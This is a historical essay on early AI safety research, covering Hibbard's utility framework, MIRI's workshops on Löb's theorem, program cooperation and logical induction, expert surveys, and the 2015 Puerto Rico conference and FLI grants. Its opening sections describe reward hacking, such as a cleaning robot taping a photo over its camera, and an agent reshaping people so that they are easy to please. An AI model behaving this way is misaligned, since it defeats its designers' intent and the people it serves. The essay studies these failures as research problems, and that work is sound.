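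Hibbard explains the framework clearly. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, and the record so far is its history *h*. The agent values histories by two rules:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing *o* after taking action *a*. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, u(h) is the latest reward, which is part of what the agent observes.

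Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. It can mop, or it can tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. If it is designed to maximise reward, it will choose the photograph when that brings more reward for less effort. Ring and Orseau argued that reinforcement-learning agents will delude themselves in this way, altering their own observations whatever the state of the world. Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", which he presented as a poster, makes a related argument about agents that modify their environment to collect reward without doing what their designers wanted. Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from experience, treating rewards as evidence of what is valuable rather than as valuable in themselves.

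Hibbard's own solution, for the 2012 conference, was to define utility over the agent's model of the world:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u₀(h, z)

The agent has a model *q* of its environment. Each *z* is a hidden sequence of events that would fit what the agent has seen, and u₀ scores those events. The robot remembers taping the photograph over its lens, so it knows the picture carries no information about the floor. Its estimate of how clean the floor is doesn't improve, and neither does its utility. This also gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working, though Hibbard notes that the reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where the agent no longer needs to look.

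The agent still needs the right u₀, and Hibbard thought this was a circular problem, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has them. He proposed using two systems. The first observes people and builds a model of them, including their values, without acting in the world. The second acts, and scores each possible future by using the model to predict how those people would rate it. If it predicted the ratings they would give as they would be in that future, it could score well by changing people until they were easy to please. So Hibbard had it predict the ratings they would give as they were when the second system started work.

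The proof that the first system is safe is short and sound on its assumptions, but it depends heavily on one of them. Hibbard assumes that "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" will talk with all these people while the first system watches. Anyone who already had such agents would have solved much of the problem. The papers of 2011 and 2012 did much more to state failures precisely than to prevent them. Still, a precisely stated failure gives other researchers something to work on, and Goertzel had complained, with some justice, that the institute's argument didn't.

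### Oxford, and a survey of the people in the room

FHI was meanwhile building its own series of meetings. In July 2008 it held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, which covered AI among many dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. A book on the same subject, published that year, included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. In an informal survey, conference participants gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and 19% for extinction from any cause. The Winter Intelligence meeting of January 2011 dealt only with machine intelligence. Thirty-five of its 41 participants answered a questionnaire, and the median answer gave human-level AI a 50% chance of being developed by 2050.

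In December 2012, researchers trying to build AGI and those worried about its risks shared a venue. The fifth AGI conference met in Oxford from 8 to 11 December, according to dblp, and FHI ran a companion conference, AGI Impacts, on the risks and consequences of AGI. One paper there, later posted in parts, assessed five of the most famous predictions in AI. *AI prediction case study 5* is the part on Omohundro's drives. Another of the five predictions came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. The FHI researchers who made the assessment were sympathetic to Omohundro's argument, but it was still getting more attention than four years earlier, when it had been a ten-minute workshop talk.

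The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom used the Oxford meeting for a survey that people cited for years. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" result |
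|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in AGI-12 and AGI Impacts | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, or 68%. People who attended the December conference in Oxford on the impacts of AGI already thought that AGI was coming and that its impacts would be large, and they were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited authors. As a result, the combined date is ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' answer, and the combined probability of catastrophe is more than double theirs. The combined figures are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

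The most-cited authors are a better guide, though 71 of them did not reply, and those who thought the questions foolish were probably the least likely to reply. Still, the 29 who replied gave an average probability of 8% to an outcome the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the general comfort among scientists that the AAAI panel had wanted to convey to the public.

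## What did MIRI's research workshops of 2012 to 2016 produce?

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 23 workshops up to the end of 2016. The first took place in Berkeley in November 2012, a month before the Oxford meetings. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley), and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google spent a week trying to express one worry about self-improving AI mathematically.

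Most of the workshops had eight to thirteen participants and lasted from a weekend to nine days. The April 2013 workshop ran for three weeks, though MIRI planned for everyone except the original four to leave after nine days. The outsiders, who worked with MIRI's staff, were mostly mathematicians, logicians and programmers from universities and technology companies. MIRI also took applications from people with a strong background in mathematics.

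| Date | Workshops | Participants at each | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 1, lasting eight days | 4 | How an AI could trust its successor |
| April 2013 | 1, lasting three weeks | 12 | The same, and cooperation between programs |
| July–December 2013 | 4, each lasting a week | 8–13 | Self-trust, decision theory, probabilities for mathematical statements |
| May 2014 | 1, lasting nine days | 9, all returning | Several open problems |
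| May–August 2015 | 6 long weekends | 9–11 | Introductions to MIRI's research problems |
| April 2016 | 1 long weekend | 8 | Systems that model themselves |
| May–June 2016 | 4, of one or two days | 14–20 | Colloquium series with FHI |
| August–December 2016 | 5 long weekends | 8–13 | Agent foundations (2) and machine learning (3) |

MIRI used its early workshops to prove theorems, but in 2015 it began using them to find people. The same four staff members attended all six introductory workshops, and 40 outsiders each came to one to hear about open problems and start projects on them. The 2016 Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI ran with FHI, was closer to ordinary AI research. Its four workshops dealt with transparency, tolerance of errors, specifying what people want, and how agents should treat one another. By then MIRI had announced a second research programme, on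 machine learning, and three small workshops on that subject followed before the end of the year.

### Why an AI would struggle to trust its successor

The first workshop focused on a problem called the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will be smarter and will meet situations nobody has foreseen. Instead, it needs to argue in general that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor will do only what it has proved to be safe and whatever it proves is true.

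A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the middle step of this argument if both AIs use the same proof system. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □φ for "the system has a proof of the sentence φ". For any system that includes Peano arithmetic, the theorem is:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

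The formula □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this formula only for sentences that it can also prove, although one would expect a good system to prove it for every sentence, since its proofs are supposed to be reliable. If a system proved the formula for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and nobody could rely on its proofs.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then φ". Anyone who had a proof of L could combine it with the fact that L has a proof, and get φ. The system can formalise that reasoning, so it proves that □L implies □φ. We assumed that it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves that □L implies φ, which is L. It can then prove that L has a proof, and φ follows.

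An AI could still trust a successor that used a weaker system. If the AI's own system had strength ten, it could trust a successor of strength nine, which could trust one of strength eight, and after ten generations the system would have no strength left. This is a problem for an AI that is meant to rewrite itself many times.

### The reflection principle

Christiano came to the first workshop proposing to avoid the obstacle by assigning probabilities to sentences where proof was unavailable. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the four participants spent the week showing that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that looked as if it might work.

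Their result concerns a close relative of Löb's theorem. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false". Christiano wanted a language that could at least describe how probable its own sentences are. Let P give every sentence a probability, and let the language include a symbol for P. The reflection principle is:

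If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

If the probability that P assigns to φ lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Yudkowsky's example is a sentence W, "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". If you gave W a probability of 20%, the principle would make you certain that your probability was below 30%. You would then be certain that W was true, so you should have given it 100%. A probability of 50% also fails, because you would be certain that W was false. At exactly 30%, the principle makes you certain that your probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not whether it is below 30%. You can then think there is a 30% chance that it is very slightly below, so you can give W a probability of 30% without contradiction.

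So the principle avoids the liar's paradox, with a small limitation. A reasoner can know its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. A coauthor of the draft paper compared this to programming, where sensible programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

The group proved that a suitable P exists but had no way to compute it, and Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle still stood. One reader of the draft noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated. The proof had established a stronger claim, so Christiano's group corrected the statement. Another reader ran into a problem when trying to use P in an agent that makes decisions. Such an agent assigns probability zero to actions it is not going to take, so the principle hardly limits what it believes would happen if it took them.

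MIRI nevertheless made large claims for the work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, and Yudkowsky called it "a possible fundamental triumph". The publicity reached mathematicians, including John Baez of the University of California, Riverside, who wrote about the draft that spring and attended a workshop in December.

That November, Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who had been at the April workshop, objected that MIRI had oversold the result. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving Löb's problem, and that computer scientists routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no method works for every program. He wanted MIRI to show a concrete case where the obstacle would matter. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance. But he thought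 that nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs match reality", and that such an account was worth having.

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician at Bristol University who had attended the same workshop, gave the fullest reply. Fallenstein argued that an AI might change itself a billion times, and that ordinary judgement is not reliable enough to get every change right. The first AI also can't examine the design of the millionth, so it has to reason from how each AI chooses the next, which is where Löb's theorem applies. Fallenstein was right that program analysis doesn't deal with this case. But Fallenstein assumed that advanced AI will choose its modifications by formal proof, and Steinhardt's doubts about that have held up better. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, and neither they nor their developers prove that the next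 model will be safe.

### Programs that cooperate

The same theorem proved useful in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they get 1 point each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. Suppose the players are computer programs, and each can read the other's code before choosing.

One program that does well here cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but the opponent might also be simulating it, and neither would finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds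 a proof and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each is waiting for proof about the other, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then takes five steps:

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
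2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the formula in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ. So the system proves "A and B", and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs need not share any code and can use somewhat different proof systems. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as arithmetic is sound, because FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

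FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it would score more by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test. FairBot passes it, but only if PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger proof system for the second proof. Proving that FairBot will defect requires showing that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, which takes the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results. They also looked for a best possible program of this type and ran into several obstacles to defining one.

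This is the clearest case of a workshop producing a paper. All six authors attended in April 2013, and MIRI describes the paper as the participants' improvement on earlier work by one of them, Patrick LaVictoire. Vladimir Slepnev, who doesn't appear on a workshop list until September, had already proved the central theorem, that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft. The group contributed the general theory, PrudentBot and a finished text, which appeared at a workshop of the 2014 AAAI conference.

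Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch, another participant in the April 2013 workshop, addressed this by extending Löb's theorem to agents with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

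### From the December notes to logical induction

Other workshops studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, a question that Christiano's work had raised. The main result of the July 2013 workshop was negative. Someone who checks more and more even numbers, and finds that each is the sum of two primes, should become more confident that they all are. Ideally, a reasoner would approach certainty about every true generalisation of this kind. Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved that if a logically consistent scheme does this and a computer can approximate it, the scheme must give probability zero to some true statements of a more complex form, such as "for every number there is another for which...".

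The December workshop began from a different failure. If 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property, and you pick one by a complicated formula, then with no other information you should be 90% confident that it has the property. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explains that the best scheme then available, by Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, gives about 50%.

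Earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so MIRI tried having participants write theirs up during the workshop and in the days after. Seven short notes came out within about a week. MIRI lists one by Jeremy Hahn on the 90% problem, three by Fallenstein, and one each by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Nisan Stiennon. Yudkowsky's note, "The Procrastination Paradox", is about an AI that must eventually press a button. If the AI fully trusts its successors, it can prove that one of them will press the button, and so not press it itself. Each successor can reason the same way, so the button may never be pressed. Too much self-trust is therefore also a problem. One of Fallenstein's notes describes a safer approach, an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. This is a weaker guarantee than proving that everything in the next theory is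 true.

The experiment succeeded in getting results out, whereas MIRI still lists much of the work from April and September 2013 as being written up. The notes were rough, though. When a reader challenged the example in Hahn's note, Hahn replied that the rushed writing might have led to an error.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), MIRI's best-known piece of mathematics, addresses both problems. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. Suppose the market prices "this program will output 3" at 70 cents and "this program will output 4" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will pay out at most $1, because the program can't output both. The trader gains at least 30 cents without knowing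 what the program does.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that sets prices on claims so that no trading strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and show that many other good properties follow. For example, if the late digits of π are too hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. Demski's scheme had failed to make this kind of statistical judgement.

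The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly speaking, given that it will later think φ likely, it considers φ likely now. This is a form of the self-trust that the first workshop was looking for. But the method does not approach certainty about every true generalisation, and the paper cites Sawin and Demski's 2013 result to explain why it could not do so while keeping its other properties. The algorithm is unusable in practice because it is extremely inefficient and many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

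The paper therefore draws partly on problems from the 2013 workshops, but no workshop produced it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Scott Garrabrant developed the method while working on a problem that MIRI had discussed about six months earlier. MIRI had simple algorithms for recognising patterns in what is provable and others for recognising statistical patterns, and was surprised to find that they conflicted.

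### Did the workshops incubate the field?

MIRI's attendance lists show who came and when. One copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops* repeats the July 2013 names under April. But the April names in the other copy match those MIRI announced beforehand and include all six of the FairBot paper's authors. The table covers the logical induction paper's five authors and three people who later became prominent in alignment research. It leaves out the colloquium series, for which MIRI lists institutions instead of names.

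| Person | First workshop and affiliation then | Later workshops up to August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015, UCLA | August 2016 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016, UC Berkeley | None |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013, UC Berkeley | July 2013, August 2016 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013, Google | May 2014, all six in 2015, August 2016 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013, Stanford | Two in August 2016 |
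| Paul Christiano | November 2012, UC Berkeley | April, September and December 2013, May 2014, August 2016 |
| Jan Leike | November 2013, Freiburg | June 2015 |
| Jacob Hilton | November 2013, Oxford | May 2015 |

The workshops seem to have been a good way for MIRI to recruit. The logical induction paper had five authors, all of whom had come to workshops as outsiders before they joined the staff. Seven staff members attended the agent foundations workshop of August 2016, and all but Yudkowsky had first appeared on a workshop list with another affiliation. The introductory workshops led to fewer hires relative to their attendance. Ten of the 40 outsiders who attended them in 2015 appear on a later list, and by the end of 2017 three of them (Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat) were at MIRI, which was still a lot for an institute with a handful of researchers.

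Some of these people were already studying the subject seriously before they came. Three months before his first MIRI workshop, Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, described spending a day with three others on papers by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. This was a "MIRIx" workshop, a local meeting run by enthusiasts. Another MIRIx workshop, in Seattle, led to a follow-up on the reflection principle, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*. People this interested in logical uncertainty may well have found a way to work on it without attending a workshop in Berkeley.

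The case that the workshops influenced the wider field is weaker. Christiano brought his main idea to the first workshop, so his interest in the problem predated it. Leike later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hilton worked at OpenAI and then at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Each of them attended two MIRI workshops, for ten days in all. Christiano and Leike never appear on the same workshop list. In 2017 they co-wrote an influential paper on training AI from human preferences, which has little to do with Löb's theorem.

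Ten days at a workshop could still have influenced a student deciding what to work on. When the Oxford workshop took place in November 2013, two organisations did nearly all the work on AI safety, and Leike and Hilton spent a week there with people from both. Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez attended a workshop in April 2017 and Evan Hubinger attended one in July 2018. All three became well known in AI safety, but their attendance is weaker evidence of the workshops' influence because newcomers by then had many other ways into the field. The obvious comparison is with rejected applicants, but MIRI's lists include only people who attended.

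### Open Philanthropy's reviews

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's mathematics came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund the institute. MIRI submitted five recent results. Four technical advisers split the work of reviewing four of them, and seven professors and a graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Dewey and two of the advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop.

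Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might do in one to three years. The advisers also broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because MIRI had "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" other researchers who were doing useful work.

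These reviews provide little direct evidence about the 2013 workshops. Open Philanthropy asked mostly for work by newer staff, and partly avoided older papers because Christiano might have helped to write them. The paper that did best, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, was about getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Fallenstein and Kumar had both attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with no good way to tell whether MIRI had made progress.

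Logical induction partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind. It had been one of the five results, but it was unpublished at the time, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation then reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this review as a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it made the grant because it now saw a real chance that unusual research would turn out to be extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, still listed workshops for computer scientists among the activities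 for that grant.

Agent foundations did not become the main approach to AI safety. The most capable systems came from deep learning, the case where the advisers had expected the research to help least, and most safety researchers went to work on those systems. In 2024 MIRI itself put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left to continue independently. Researchers elsewhere have used the work on cooperating programs more than the workshops' other work, perhaps because it needs no assumptions about how advanced AI will work. Critch later joined Stuart Russell and Michael Dennis, who had attended a MIRI workshop in 2017, in writing about its surprises and problems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives cooperation between two FairBots using Löb's theorem in the same way as the Berkeley group did twelve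 years earlier.

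## What changed after the 2015 Puerto Rico conference?

MIRI planned six introductory workshops for the summer of 2015 to prepare for newcomers. According to its *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI expected the newcomers because of FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January that year.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted leading AI researchers from universities and companies to meet one another, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) lists the scientific organising committee, which is the best clue to how FLI chose whom to invite. Its eleven members included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI's 2009 panel, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and all three founders of DeepMind. Only Max Tegmark came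 from FLI, and nobody came from FHI or MIRI. This membership gave professors who would have ignored an invitation to a Singularity Summit good reason to consider this one.

About 80 people took part, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015), and FLI's caption to the group photograph lists 79 names. At least nine of those people worked at FHI or MIRI. Others, such as Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau, had already published papers on how an AI's goals could go wrong. FLI invited no reporters and applied the Chatham House Rule. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the press, and afterwards it wouldn't release a full list of attendees.

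Only one of the four long sessions was about superintelligence. The others covered the economy, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics. The organisers also left more than two hours free each afternoon for small groups on the beach. The speakers at the superintelligence session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Selman, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical of the idea. Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg joined the discussion afterwards.

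### A letter that sceptics could sign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on 11 January. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), it had already circulated at the conference. The letter's text (FLI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) contains neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction". The signatories agree that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should learn to avoid "potential pitfalls". They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The closest they come to describing the alignment problem is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

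Hardly any AI researcher could object to what the letter said, and more than 11,000 people have signed it. They include Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as well as Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, none of whom is in the group photograph. Selman also signed, but told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He hoped the letter would calm the public. Another signatory, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, later argued in public that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell, who had also signed, co-wrote a reply in MIT Technology Review titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

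Some reporters made FLI's open letter sound much scarier than it was. CNET, for example, titled its story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). This sort of coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders. *Popular Science* took her side and wrote that only an extreme minority of AI researchers were very worried about superintelligence. After Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, the magazine added a note saying it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

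The research agenda that came with the letter was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with short-term questions, such as which jobs AI would automate first, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. For computer scientists they listed four problems:

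- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure those requirements are the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct a system that is already running.

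The long-term part takes up the same four problems for systems that might outperform people at most mental tasks. Much of it would have been familiar to people at a MIRI workshop, including the Löbian obstacle, which appears under verification, and Omohundro's drives and corrigibility, which appear under control. But Russell and his coauthors were careful to attribute the more alarming ideas to others ("It has been argued that..."), and they quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

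The insurance argument justifies some spending, but it doesn't help determine how much to spend or whether any item on the list would reduce the risk. It did make the agenda easy to support, since a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign because of its first half.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk told the participants about his gift at the end of the conference, and FLI announced it on 15 January. He capped the first round of grants at $6 million, to be paid at $2 million a year for three years, so any project lasting only one or two years would leave money unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the final total, partly to get around this problem. Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winners, who shared about $7 million. Bostrom received $1.5 million for an Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, and MIRI received $299,310.

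The competition was rushed, and its terms put off some good applicants. FLI's reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because the systems that now most worry safety researchers came from deep learning.

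Four of the funded researchers show the range of the programme:

- Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley was about learning what people want by watching what they do. In 2016 his group published a mathematical model in which a robot and a person both benefit when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows the goals. The robot therefore has a reason to keep learning from the person. That August Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which became one of the main academic groups in alignment.
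- Owain Evans, at Oxford, studied the same problem for people who make mistakes. If a dieter walks past a doughnut shop and gives in, a program that assumes people are rational will conclude that the dieter wanted doughnuts all along. Evans and his colleagues built models that allow for temptation and false beliefs. He later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley that studies misalignment in language models.
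- Manuela Veloso, at Carnegie Mellon, worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Her team's robots, which travelled around a campus building, learned to describe their routes in words. She left in 2018 to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan.
- Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used grant money for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in 2016. He is now a professor at Berkeley.

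At least the first of these projects continued work that Russell had been publishing since 1998 on how to infer goals from behaviour. The funding may have let him do more of it sooner.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) comes closest to evaluating the whole programme. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though some of the workshops were ones where grant-holders only took part. Daniel Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding itself, and probably wouldn't have happened without the grants. These 13 projects make up about a third of the 37. Another eight grants went to effective altruists who would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

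Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. He was also partly judging his own work, since he had helped write the research priorities and run the competition. Even so, Open Philanthropy became more worried that some academics would relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. This is a risk when a field suddenly has more money than researchers to use it, and counting papers would not reveal it.

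### Open Philanthropy changes its mind

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, expected to spend the conference answering objections. He wrote in MIRI's account that he instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were hard problems ahead and that people wanted to work on them together. He published the post the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, so he had a reason to make the year sound momentous. Holden Karnofsky's account is more useful because he had been a critic and explained what changed his mind.

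The Singularity Summits had left Karnofsky unconvinced. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote in 2016 that he used to assume a topic that important must have experts, and that if they weren't endorsing MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing the risk. By June 2014 he was already guessing that the field was neglecting the problem.

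Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then came out, and Karnofsky called the reaction to it the "most dramatic update". He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or criticize it harshly, but Russell agreed with its central worry, and the criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him. Open Philanthropy had begun its own inquiry into AI risk, but paused it when it heard about FLI's plans and sent Steinhardt and Howie Lempel to San Juan. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update". Karnofsky later agreed, but he ranked the conference behind the book and said the conference had solidified a change already under way.

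The letter alone could not have done this. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy said it didn't know whether the signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of AI, but argued that it hardly mattered. Their endorsement would be a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so, which was also a reason for concern.

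This argument makes more sense as a reply to Karnofsky's old rule of thumb, though it sounds as if nothing could count against it. He had suspected that experts had a devastating rebuttal they hadn't shared. In San Juan, many of them spent a long weekend with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, with no reporters present and a whole session on the subject. If anyone had such a rebuttal, that was the time to give it, and Open Philanthropy's two delegates would have heard it. Karnofsky relied on reports from the meeting as well as the letter when he concluded that he had been wrong. The private discussion probably mattered more in this case than the public text.

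In March 2015, after the conference, Open Philanthropy's top priority was biosecurity rather than AI risk, and its staff wondered whether Musk's money had left anything for them to fund. Karnofsky made AI central to his plans only in 2016, after he had helped with FLI's grants, commissioned a survey of the field from Dewey and decided that transformative AI might come sooner than he had thought.

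### What would have happened anyway

A list of dates shows how much else was going on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Open Philanthropy starts looking into AI risk |
| May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek publish a joint warning |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Musk calls AI humanity's biggest existential threat |
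| December 2014 | Hawking gives his warning to the BBC; Stanford announces its hundred-year study of AI |
| 2–5 January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference |
| 11 and 15 January 2015 | FLI publishes the letter, then announces Musk's gift |
| Late January 2015 | The AAAI's conference includes a workshop on AI and ethics |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk one of its priorities |
| July 2015 | FLI names the winners of its grants |
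| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |

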